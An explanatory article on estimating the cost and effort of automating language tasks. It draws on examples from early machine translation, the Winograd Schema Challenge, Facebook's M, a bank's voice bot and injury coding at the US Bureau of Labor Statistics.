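# Estimating the effort needed to automate a language task

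## What automating a language task involves

A language task is a piece of work whose input and output are mainly text or speech, with a stated standard for success. Examples include translating a contract, answering a customer's email and sorting the post. The effort of automating a language task is everything an organisation spends to have a machine do it to that standard. Forecasters estimate this effort when they predict which kinds of work machines will take over, and managers estimate it when they decide whether to pay for a project. Both groups' estimates are often far too high or far too low.

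Suppose an insurer receives 1,000,000 letters a year. A clerk paid $30 an hour reads each letter for two minutes and sends it to one of 40 queues, such as new claims, complaints or changes of address. This costs $1 a letter, or $1 million a year. Somebody at the insurer asks whether AI could do the work.

### Four things to settle first

That question has no answer until the insurer has decided what the inputs are, what counts as success, what error rate is acceptable and who checks the output.

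The inputs are often less simple than they sound. Letters may be typed or handwritten, in one language or six, and one page long or thirty. Some raise two matters at once, such as a complaint within a claim. A system that can handle only typed, single-page letters does a different task from the one the clerks do now.

Setting the standard of success takes more work than it seems to, because people who do a task for a living disagree about the right output. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has a job much like the insurer's. It collects short written accounts of workplace injuries, such as a nurse straining her lower back while catching a patient who slipped, and assigns each one standard codes for details such as the occupation, the type of injury and the body part. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) reports that when the bureau asked regional experts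 to code a sample of 1,000 cases, pairs of experts agreed on average 70.4% of the time. Some of the disagreement came from the task itself. A worker described as "firefighter/paramedic", for example, fits two occupation codes, and the text gives no way to choose. The bureau therefore had to build a standard before it could evaluate a machine. Three experts in different regions independently coded each case from scratch, and national staff settled the disagreements. For two of the cases, a national expert decided that no reliable occupation code was possible.

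The error rate is the share of cases in which the output fails the stated standard. Zero is rarely the right target, since staff make errors too. Measured against the standard the bureau built, its 2011 manual process, including reviews, assigned the right code for the body part in 84.4% of cases, but for the event behind the injury in only 52.4%. Matching the staff is therefore a much lower bar for the event code than for the body part code. The choice of bar also has a large effect on cost. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that good accuracy can be fairly cheap while near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more. They fitted their model to computer vision (software that interprets images) and expect the same pattern in language because language models also show diminishing returns to more data and computing.

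Someone must then check the outputs. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a description of what a task should accomplish from a description of how to verify an output. "Solve x³ − x = 0" provides both, since anyone can put the answer back into the equation. For most office work, describing the task does not establish how to verify the output. Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its customer-service chatbot had stated wrongly, and the paper proposes writing such policies in a form that allows a check on each answer. Where nobody has written such a check, people must judge the outputs, and the estimate should include their time. BLS takes a middle course, accepting a machine-assigned code only if the model's confidence exceeds a preset threshold and having staff code the rest.

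### How a language model is built and adapted

Automating a language task now usually involves a large language model, a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. The model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. English averages roughly 1.4 tokens per word.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a large body of text, and each error leads to small adjustments in its parameters, the numerical weights that determine its output. This stage is not specific to sorting an insurer's letters into queues. Researchers call that a downstream task, meaning any task other than next-token prediction on which they later test or use a pretrained model.

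*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full timetable for training an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs (specialised chips). About 47 of those days went on pretraining and two shorter stages that extend it, and about 9 on everything afterwards. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $2.75 million. That covers training with a recipe the team had already worked out, with no major new research along the way.

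Developers plan such runs with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and its training compute (the amount of arithmetic used in training). *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers fitted a scaling law to more than 400 models and concluded that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of its predecessor Gopher, on more text with the same compute. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on a broad knowledge benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models), against Gopher's 60.0%. The scaling law predicts next-token error, and estimating a score on a downstream task from that error is a further step with its own uncertainty.

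An organisation rarely pretrains its own model. It adapts one that somebody else has built, and the simplest way to do so is prompting, which means putting instructions in the model's input without changing the model itself. The insurer could supply a letter, a list of the 40 queues and an instruction to pick one. Few-shot prompting adds some worked examples. Türkoğlu notes that prompts in the original tests of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, typically held 10 to 100 examples. Examples raised GPT-3's score on a trivia benchmark from 64.3% to 71.2%, but even with them it did little better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Current models are far stronger, but examples in a prompt work by the same mechanism.

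Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model itself by training it on examples of the task. For the insurer, these would be old letters paired with the right queue. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining. Türkoğlu reports that when OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a model that followed instructions, fine-tuning on written answers took 4.9 units of computation, against 3,640 for pretraining. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates that a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, costs about $26,000 to pretrain and about $100 to fine-tune on 500,000 examples. Compute figures like OpenAI's leave out the cost of paying people to write or label the examples, which is often the main expense.

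Reinforcement learning doesn't require example answers for the model to copy. The model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer; OpenAI's version took 60 of the same units. It can also come from simple rules. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rules that checked whether an answer was correct and properly formatted, and its accuracy on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

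That only works where an automatic check exists. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who considers the existence of such a check the best single predictor of which tasks neural networks will master. He reasons that a model can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic score for each. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* cautions that verification might prove harder than training the models. Letter sorting looks easy to check automatically, provided the insurer kept a record of where each old letter went and trusts that record.

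These methods produce two kinds of system. A general model is a single language model that people use for many tasks by giving it instructions or examples. A narrow model, such as the BLS coding system, is trained or fine-tuned for one task or a small family of tasks. The two differ in both setup and running costs.

### Six parts of effort

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates what it would cost US firms to automate visual tasks. Its cost model has entries for engineering, data, training and running the system. A model for language tasks also needs entries for specification and checking, because the right output is often open to dispute.

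- Specification means deciding what comes in, what should go out and how many errors are acceptable, and then writing it down. The three-expert exercise at BLS belongs here.
- Data means examples to train on and examples to test with. BLS had more than 1.3 million coded cases left over from its ordinary work. An organisation without such a store has to pay people to label examples or pay for machines to generate them, and generation isn't free either: *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports about 4.9 million GPU hours spent on synthetic training data for the Olmo 3 family. The main 32-billion-parameter run used about 1.4 million, though on a different chip, so the two figures don't compare directly.
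- Training covers the computing for any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, including the repeats. It is zero if prompting suffices. It also recurs, since the world drifts away from the examples and accuracy falls; Svanberg and colleagues budget for retraining at regular intervals.
- Engineering connects the model to everything around it, which for the insurer means the scanners at one end and the 40 queues at the other, and keeps the connections working.
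- Running costs are what the organisation pays to process each item. They grow with volume, whereas most of the other parts are largely the same for a thousand letters as for a million.
- Checking is the work of finding and correcting bad outputs. For mathematics problems with known answers a short program does it at almost no cost. For most office work some of it falls to people.

An unexpected change can affect several of these at once. In 2020, BLS sent every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to human coders because the cases were new and numerous. It resumed coding them automatically only after adding them to the training process. Starting with the 2023 survey year, BLS also adopted a new version of its injury classification, so it had to convert its old training examples to the new codes.

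### Three meanings of "automated"

People who say that AI has automated a task may mean any of three things, which can happen years apart. A machine may have done the task in a demonstration on hand-picked inputs, it may have matched people's score on a benchmark, or it may do the ordinary flow of work to the required standard for less than the staff cost.

At the BLS, people were still assigning some injury codes seven years after a test result that looked like parity with humans. Measure cites his own research from 2014 as suggesting that algorithms could assign all the injury codes at near or better than human accuracy. For that survey year, machines assigned 26% of the occupation codes and none of the others. The bureau was on course for nearly half of the main codes for 2016, and reached about 85% of all codes for 2019 and about 92% for 2021–22. It moved to better models during this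 time, adopting deep neural networks in 2018 and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2021, so caution doesn't explain the whole delay.

Even when a machine can do a task, it may not be cheaper than people. Svanberg and colleagues imagine a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera and a trained model could in principle do the checking and save about $14,000 a year, but such a system costs far more than that to develop, install and maintain. They estimate that, across US businesses, tasks accounting for only 23% of the wages paid for visual work were worth automating at the prices of the time. Li and colleagues, an overlapping team with a newer model, put the share at about 11% for firms acting alone, with most of the saving coming from partial automation, where people still do some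 of the work. Both figures rise when many firms split the fixed costs of one system. Neither figure transfers to language, where a firm can often start by prompting an existing model, but any employer would still have to compare the savings with the cost of the system.

Forecasts often shift between these meanings. Svanberg and colleagues criticize studies of "AI exposure" for this, because they rate tasks by whether AI could in principle do them. One such study found that language models could at least partly automate about half of all tasks. Readers can easily mistake this for a prediction about jobs, though it includes no costs or dates. A forecast that AI will sort insurers' letters by a given year is ambiguous in the same way, so two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it came true.

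Some forecasters do keep the meanings separate. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, written soon after GPT-3 appeared, extended the trend in benchmark scores and then separately considered whether a model with near-perfect scores could do useful work such as customer service. It concluded that such a model could probably be adapted to many specific tasks quite easily, but that putting the changes into practice could still take years. It also cautioned that models often score well on a benchmark by picking up statistical quirks in the questions, in which case a high score is weak evidence that they can do the work the benchmark was supposed to represent.

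## Language tasks whose difficulty was misjudged

People have both overestimated and underestimated the difficulty of language tasks since the first public demonstration of machine translation in 1954. Writers retell the forecasts that went badly wrong and rarely mention those that were about right, so the famous errors cannot show how often such forecasts fail. They are still useful for finding mistakes in reasoning, because in most cases the forecaster wrote the reasoning down.

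### Machine translation after 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer, which printed them in English. IBM and Georgetown University had built the system, and the story made the front pages of major American newspapers. *The first public demonstration of machine translation* (Hutchins) reconstructs how the system worked, using a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings and just six rules. According to IBM, it translated more than sixty sentences, mostly short statements from organic chemistry such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes."

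Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, told reporters that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. He nonetheless forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machines might be translating in important areas of several languages, and guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. That is 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary but about 17 times its number of rules, so each rule would have had to cover far more words.

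The design of the system gave little reason to expect this. Each dictionary entry had numerical codes that made the computer check a neighbouring entry and then choose between two English equivalents or swap the order of two words. The Russian stem "ugl-", for example, became "angle" with one ending and "coal" with another. Hutchins shows that the codes did not distinguish nouns from verbs and that the team had devised many of them to make particular sentences come out well, though to a reporter they looked like a general method for resolving ambiguity. The sample had no questions, negatives or sentences with more than one clause. It also largely avoided "the" and "a". Russian has no articles, so any real system would constantly have to decide where to put them.

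The demonstration did attract money. The CIA, working through the National Science Foundation, gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and nearly $1.5 million after that. The enlarged Georgetown team studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, which the funders had set up, reported on a decade of machine translation research. ALPAC (1966) put US government spending on machine translation and closely related subjects at some $20 million, and concluded that nobody had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human help. The Georgetown project tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, but needed people to correct the text afterwards. This postediting made the whole process more expensive and slightly slower than ordinary human translation.

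The committee also had results from a test with Russian physics documents, in which people reading uncorrected machine translations were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Postediting narrowed these gaps, but comprehension was still 13% lower. The samples printed in the report show why the raw output was hard to read. When one system had no way to select among candidate words, it printed all of them, producing phrases like "sun/sunny/solar activity".

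ALPAC found the older sentences from the Georgetown-IBM system more readable than these samples and called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that the comparison was unfair, since the 1954 system was a showcase for a small range of sentences and never a prototype. The objection is fair, and it also identifies the error in the original forecast. Dostert extrapolated from sentences his own team had chosen to suit six rules. Success on those sentences gave almost no information about how many rules the next thousand would need.

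A second error was to forecast only the work on vocabulary and rules, leaving out the work of correcting the output and assembling the finished document. At the US Air Force's translation facility, most of the effort had moved into those two steps. Machine translation with postediting cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words there, slightly less than the $40 for staff translators but more than the $33 charged by outside contractors. Another government service delivered translations that experts judged better for $16 per 1,000 English words.

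More modest uses of computers did better. The West German armed forces had a computer print a glossary of the technical terms in a given text, in the order they appeared. In a small experiment, translators using conventional dictionaries took on average 66% more time than translators using the glossary, who also made a third fewer errors.

ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", and its report ended substantial US funding for some twenty years (Hutchins 1996, *ALPAC*). The public concluded that machine translation was hopeless, but the report was more careful. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT and was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but thought it "anybody's guess" when researchers would have the knowledge to do it.

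### "The box was in the pen"

In 1951, MIT gave Yehoshua Bar-Hillel the first research post in machine translation. He later made the best-known argument that the field's main goal, high-quality translation without human help, was a mistake because machines could not achieve it. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) bases this argument on a very short story. Little John is looking for his toy box. He finds it: "The box was in the pen." John is happy.

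"Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. When a story says that a boy found his toy box in the pen, any reader of English picks the enclosure without noticing the choice. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

Bar-Hillel's opponents had a standard reply, taken from a 1949 memorandum by Warren Weaver, the mathematician whose ideas had started the field. Weaver proposed that a machine could determine an ambiguous word's meaning by looking at enough of the words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works for intelligent readers because they also use knowledge that isn't in the text, in this case the rough sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens. A machine, he argued, could process the whole paragraph, or even the whole book, and still lack that knowledge.

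Colleagues then asked why one couldn't simply give the machine the knowledge. Bar-Hillel thought this would mean supplying a "universal encyclopedia" along with the dictionary, which he called "utterly chimerical". People know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Somebody who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

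Bar-Hillel granted that such sentences might be rare in scientific writing, and that a whole article might contain none. But as long as they turned up sometimes, a translation service that promised human quality would need a human editor. He therefore advised pursuing partly mechanized translation. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), the survey to which his argument was an appendix, describes commercial translation of this kind, at high quality, as attainable in the near future in one of its section headings.

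For the next few decades, this forecast was much better than Dostert's. Six years later, ALPAC found the editors still at work. Bar-Hillel's error was extending the forecast too far. He sometimes limited it to "the foreseeable future" and sometimes applied it to any "imaginable" program. By 1962 he had settled on the stronger version, writing that the quality of fully autonomous translation, even of scientific material, "will never approach that of qualified human translators" (Bar-Hillel, 1962).

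Bar-Hillel's argument failed at the step about the encyclopedia. He was right that the sentence alone doesn't settle the meaning of "pen", but he assumed that a machine could get the missing knowledge only if people deliberately supplied it, along with a scheme for drawing inferences. Pretraining supplies neither explicitly, yet a model learns from it many regularities about boxes, pens and what fits into what. No one in 1960 had reason to expect this, so the argument was a reasonable account of the methods then known, but not a proof about methods in general.

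Bar-Hillel's appendix also contains a warning about effort that has held up better than the appendix's conclusion. A 20-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible word-by-word renderings, so a program that cut these to about 80 seemed to have completed most of the task. Bar-Hillel called this the "80% fallacy", a phrase he borrowed from earlier researchers. He wrote that the remaining 20% would take many times the effort of the first 80%, and that a few percent would be impossible to achieve with any amount of effort.

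Suppose the insurer spends $100,000 on a system that correctly sorts 800,000 of its 1,000,000 letters. If Bar-Hillel's pattern holds, sorting the other 200,000 would cost far more than another $100,000, because those are the letters that are handwritten, raise two matters or cause disagreement among the clerks. A manager who assumed that cost was proportional to the number of letters would budget only $25,000 for them. Bar-Hillel's claim that some of the remaining work can never be automated has less support, because it depended on the same view of what knowledge a machine could acquire.

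### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010, fifty years after Bar-Hillel, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed testing machines on the same kind of sentence, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The machine has to decide which of the two objects "it" refers to. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque named such pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis on language understanding contained an early example.

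*The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, predicted that a program could do better than guessing on its test only by using background knowledge to work out what was going on in the sentence. The two versions of a sentence differ by a word or two, so a trick that relies on word order or on the first noun must fail on one of them. The test also excludes pairs that a program could solve from word associations. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" is a bad question, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together, but replacing the racecar with a delivery truck makes it a good one. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern expected these precautions to make the test "Google-proof", meaning that access to a large body of English text would probably not help much.

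For several years, results on the Winograd Schema Challenge fitted the expectation that it would be hard. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the history. Davis and Morgenstern, who co-wrote it, had helped to design the test. Guessing scores 50%, and people score around 95%. At the only formal competition, in 2016, six systems attempted a preliminary set of 60 similar pronoun problems, and the best scored 58%. In 2018, on one version of the test, systems that used BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, still did no better than always giving the most common answer.

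Then, within a year, models largely solved the test. In May 2019 a pretrained model with some fine-tuning scored 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences. In June another scored 89.0% on a related set, and by November the score on the standard set had reached 90.1%. A forecaster who extended the trend from 2011 to 2018 would not have expected this.

Some people had predicted this. Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the puzzle but not the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, another language researcher, thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when his system made the jump in May 2019.

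Kocijan and colleagues judge that the Winograd Schema Challenge met its aims of being easy for people and easy to score, but not its third aim of adequately testing common sense. They attribute this failure to the designers' assumption that any successful system would have to resolve the pronoun with the same knowledge they would use themselves, applied in much the same way. Large models trained on large amounts of text reached the answers in a different way.

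It is still debatable how different that route was. Part of the success came from flaws in the questions. Later researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences, or 13.6%, could be solved using simple word patterns after all. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the reader must say what needs repairing, but roofs and repairs are often mentioned together in ordinary text. Another team found that scores dropped significantly when it tightened the scoring and corrected for leftover clues and for knowledge leaked from the training data. However, that team analysed systems fine-tuned on labelled examples, and Kocijan and colleagues note that its analysis doesn't apply to the later successes of models without such training. In 2022 they still considered common-sense reasoning a major unsolved problem, a judgement about the models of that time.

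The dispute has limited bearing on estimates of effort. If the task is only to resolve pronouns in ordinary sentences, a system that does so has succeeded, even if its method was unexpected. But if the pronouns were meant to test a broader ability, such as reading an insurance claim sensibly, a score of 90% doesn't establish whether the system has that ability.

The designers also wrongly assumed that schemas would be easy to write and that they could produce large numbers of them. Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, found that he could manage three an hour. Many promising sentences failed because the second version sounded unnatural or gave the answer away. The collection never reached 300 sentences, and nobody in the following decade found a reliable way to write good ones in bulk. A test can be hard to write even when the task it tests takes readers no conscious effort.

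### Tasks that a programmer can specify

In 2013, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne published an influential estimate of how susceptible different jobs were to computerisation. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, singles out one of their premises, that what computers can do ultimately depends on "the ability of a programmer to write a set of procedures or rules" for every contingency. On that premise, computers would do relatively well on problems that people could specify, with measurable criteria for success.

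Most older software followed rules that someone had written down. A payroll program, for example, works because somebody has specified how to calculate pay. If tasks can be automated only in this way, answering an open question or drafting a letter looks very hard, because no one can write down the rules for a good answer or a good letter.

Within a decade language models were doing both, and Erdil concludes that advances in deep learning proved the premise wrong. Programmers wrote the training procedure and chose the data, but they did not write the rules the model uses to answer, and in general they can't say what those rules are. The injury-coding system at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics is a small example, since it learned from cases that staff had already coded.

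Erdil's verdict is somewhat harsh on the paper as a whole, because Frey and Osborne also expected machine learning and large data sets to let computers do much more than routine work. They expected the lasting obstacles to be in areas such as creative and social intelligence. The quoted premise is hard to reconcile with that expectation. The inference from "no one can state the rules" to "no one can build the machine" was wrong, and Bar-Hillel's argument failed at a similar step.

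Erdil points out that a clear specification still matters because it makes a model easier to improve through reinforcement learning. The insurer needs a way to score the results, even though it doesn't need to write rules that separate a complaint from a claim.

The correction to Frey and Osborne soon led to another error. Between 2012 and 2019, the most successful systems learned from labelled examples to make predictions, such as whether a customer would repay a loan. Economists began to describe AI as a technology for cheap prediction and to forecast its effects accordingly. Erdil reproduces a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016 to show managers what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, programming and mathematics. In each case, Erdil argues, the forecaster imagined better versions of the systems of the day.

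Erdil argues in his essay for expecting faster progress, and his examples are all forecasts that proved too cautious. Dostert also extrapolated from the system of his day, but his forecast was too optimistic. Erdil grants that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence. He objects to using it for tasks that current systems can't do at all.

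### Assistants for open-ended requests

Facebook's M is an example of underestimated difficulty in a setting closer to office work. Facebook launched this assistant in its Messenger app in August 2015, for a small group of users in California. They could ask for almost anything a person could arrange by text or telephone, such as booking a restaurant, buying a present or disputing a bill. Facebook described M as an AI system trained and supervised by people, and said that, unlike other assistants, it would complete tasks.

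Facebook planned to have human "trainers" handle whatever the software couldn't, and to have the software learn from each request they completed. The trainers' share of the work was supposed to fall as these examples accumulated. But the service depended on people until Facebook closed it in January 2018, without ever opening it to the general public.

The mistake was probably to assume that requests would repeat. Examples help most when new requests resemble earlier ones, as new cases usually do for the injury coders at the Bureau of Labor Statistics. An assistant that invites people to ask for anything receives many requests that it has seen once or never. It must also act on the requests it understands. To change a booking, it must take the right action in the restaurant's software or phone the restaurant and deal with whoever answers, and each new kind of request can need a new connection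 of this sort. Language models have since become far better at understanding requests, but the difficulty of acting on them remains.

In a smaller case, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot was answering customers' calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls reaching staff by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised, conceding that it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors and that the jobs were not redundant.

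The bank estimated how much work staff no longer had to do from the number of calls the bot handled. Such an estimate can be wrong if total demand grows, or if the bot takes the quick calls and leaves the long ones. Suppose the insurer's system sorts 60% of a million letters, but these are the typed, single-page ones that take a clerk one minute each. If the average letter takes two minutes, the system saves 600,000 of two million minutes, or 30%. The Australian case is evidence about one bank's staffing estimate in mid-2025 and gives little information about what a better system could do now.

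### Counting letters and words

People also misjudge what current models can do when they assume that a model able to write a competent essay can count the letters in a word. In 2024, users of several leading chatbots found that the models often gave the wrong number when asked how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", a question that children can answer before they can write such an essay.

Tasks that depend on spelling can be harder for a language model than they look, because the model receives text as tokens rather than letters. "Strawberry", which has ten letters, may arrive as two or three tokens. The input doesn't directly show how each token is spelled, so the model has to learn spellings from indirect evidence during training. In a related test, which involved unscrambling letters, smaller versions of GPT-3 made almost no progress, and then performance rose quickly with size. One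 possible explanation, not yet settled, is that the task is simple once a model has learned enough spellings. This would explain why a model can fail at a task that is trivial for a person while succeeding at harder ones.

Writing to an exact word count is difficult for a different reason. A model writes from left to right, so to finish on word 200 it has to track its position and plan the ending in advance. Human writers don't usually manage this in one pass either, and instead write a draft, count, and adjust.

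Neither of these 2024 failures is good evidence about a model released in 2026. Models that write out intermediate steps can spell a word letter by letter before they count, and a model with access to a programming tool can hand the counting to a program. A model's general strength does not show that the weakness has gone, but a short script can test for it by picking a thousand words, counting the letters and comparing the results with the model's answers. The same script can check the length of a draft and return it for revision. When a weakness is this easy to detect, an organisation can often work around it with a few lines of code, so it may add little to the total effort even if the model never improves.

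| Task | Expectation | Outcome | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-English translation, 1954 | Useful in important areas within three to five years; 100 rules for 20,000 words | Too optimistic: in 1966 people still had to correct the output | Extrapolating from sentences chosen to suit six rules |
| Fully automatic, high-quality translation, 1960 | Out of reach for any imaginable program | Right for decades, too pessimistic about methods in general | Assuming that people would have to supply world knowledge explicitly |
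| Winograd schemas, 2010–12 | Only a system with common sense would pass | Best scores went from near chance in 2016 to 90.1% in 2019 | Assuming that a machine must use the method people use |
| Tasks without explicit rules, 2013 | Computers depend on rules that a programmer can write | Too pessimistic: language models learned such tasks from data | Treating "no one can state the rules" as "no one can build the machine" |
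| Facebook's M, 2015 | Human help would shrink as examples accumulated | Too optimistic: M closed in 2018, still reliant on people | Probably, expecting open-ended requests to repeat |
| Bank telephone enquiries, 2025 | A voice bot made 45 jobs redundant | Too optimistic: the bank reversed the cuts within weeks | Equating calls handled with work saved |
| Counting letters, 2024 | A model that writes well can also count letters | Too optimistic: leading chatbots often miscounted | Inferring an easy skill from a harder one |

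## Why human difficulty is a weak guide to machine difficulty

People often misjudge how hard a task will be for a machine because they usually start from how hard it is for a person. People and language models have trouble with tasks for different reasons. A clerk gets bored, makes mistakes late in the afternoon and has to look up rules she seldom uses. A language model has none of these problems, but it may miscount the zeros in a small table.

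### Skills that take no conscious effort

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. Moravec explained this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, by arguing that evolution had refined seeing and moving over an immense period, so people do both without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent and feels laborious, even where a short program can do it. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1986 that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

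The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." People recognise a face or write a persuasive paragraph without being able to state the rules they follow. In 2014 the economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain why computers had replaced much routine work but little work that depends on judgement or adaptability.

Both paradoxes lead to the same omission in an estimate. If the insurer asks a clerk to list the steps in sorting a letter, she will probably say that she reads it, decides what it is about and picks a queue. She may not mention noticing that the second sheet belongs to a different letter, recognising the pencilled note in the margin as a colleague's, or inferring from "my late husband's policy" that the policyholder has died. A budget based on her list leaves out the work of getting a machine to do these things.

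Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, holds less well for language than it once did. People understand ordinary sentences without effort, but machines struggled to do so for decades. Language models now do it well because pretraining teaches them much of what people know but cannot state. Pretraining has helped much less with skills that leave few traces in text, such as walking through a cluttered room.

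The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox can predict anything, and thinks it reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. If researchers ignore tasks that are trivial for both people and machines and tasks that are hopeless for both, the tasks they do discuss will show a mismatch between human and machine difficulty even if no general law connects the two. The paradox is therefore more useful as a warning about the clerk's list than for predicting which items a machine will fail.

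### Shortcuts in the data

A dataset may contain regularities that let a model find the right answer without the reasoning a person would use. In natural language inference, for example, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone. Although it couldn't compare the two sentences, it chose the right label for about 67% of one widely used dataset, where guessing would score about a third. It could do this because the people paid to write the sentences had habits, such as using "nobody" or "no" when they needed a contradiction.

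Because of cases like this, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* warns that it is very hard to judge how impressive a benchmark is. A person looking at a question can at best describe the reasoning she would use, and is then tempted to predict that no machine will succeed until it can reason the same way. The designers of the Winograd schemas made that prediction.

Benchmark designers often keep only the questions that a tested model gets wrong. Adversarial Natural Language Inference (ANLI) takes this unusually far. In each of three rounds, its designers trained a model on the questions from earlier rounds, then asked workers to write new ones that would fool it. GPT-3 did poorly on ANLI, and only its largest version had begun to improve. Filtering makes tests hard but less representative of ordinary work, because it selects questions that a particular model failed, whether or not people find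 them hard or anyone needs the answers.

A shortcut does no harm in practical automation as long as it keeps working. Suppose the insurer's complaints have for years arrived on a form that prints a reference number starting with C. A model trained on old letters could identify 99% of complaints from the C alone, and the task would look easy in every test on old letters. If the insurer redesigned the form and dropped the C, the model would fail because it had never learned to recognise complaints from their content.

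### Letters and digits inside tokens

GPT-3's scores jumped late on unscrambling letters and arithmetic, whereas scores on most other kinds of task rose fairly steadily as the models got better at predicting the next token. Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* attributes both jumps mainly to how narrow the tasks are. Finnveden suggests that once a model starts to learn the method, it can easily apply it every time.

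A commenter on the post blamed the tokens instead. GPT-3 used byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by merging strings of characters that often occur together. The number 4827 might reach the model as two tokens, "48" and "27", and 95 as one. A child adds 4827 and 95 column by column from the right, but a model that receives these tokens must first have learned which digits each one stands for, and there are a great many tokens to learn.

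If tokens are the obstacle, writing each number as separate digits should make progress smoother and let much smaller models match the largest GPT-3. Finnveden's explanation doesn't predict this, because separating the digits leaves the task just as narrow. The commenter made this prediction but reported no test of it.

Developers can change how a model receives numbers. Meta's first LLaMA models, released in 2023, split every number into single digits. When a model's difficulty with addition comes from the input format, a design change can reduce it without affecting how hard people find addition.

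### Closeness to common training text

During pretraining, a model gets far more practice predicting common kinds of text than rare ones. GPT-3 did especially well on tasks that involved finishing a paragraph, presumably because its training was nearly the same task. It did less well, compared with specialised systems, at answering questions about a passage.

Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested the effect more directly in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), using versions of the same task that differ only in how common they are. One task was a cipher that replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 places is common on the internet, where people use it to hide spoilers, while most other shifts are rare. A person would find them about equally tedious, but GPT-4 did much better with the common one. It also did better when the decoded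 message was a likely sequence of words, getting 51% of those messages right, compared with 13% of unlikely ones.

In 2024 the same team tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through a problem before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the right answer was a likely piece of text. Both models are now old, so the percentages matter less than the method, which can be used to test newer models for the same weakness.

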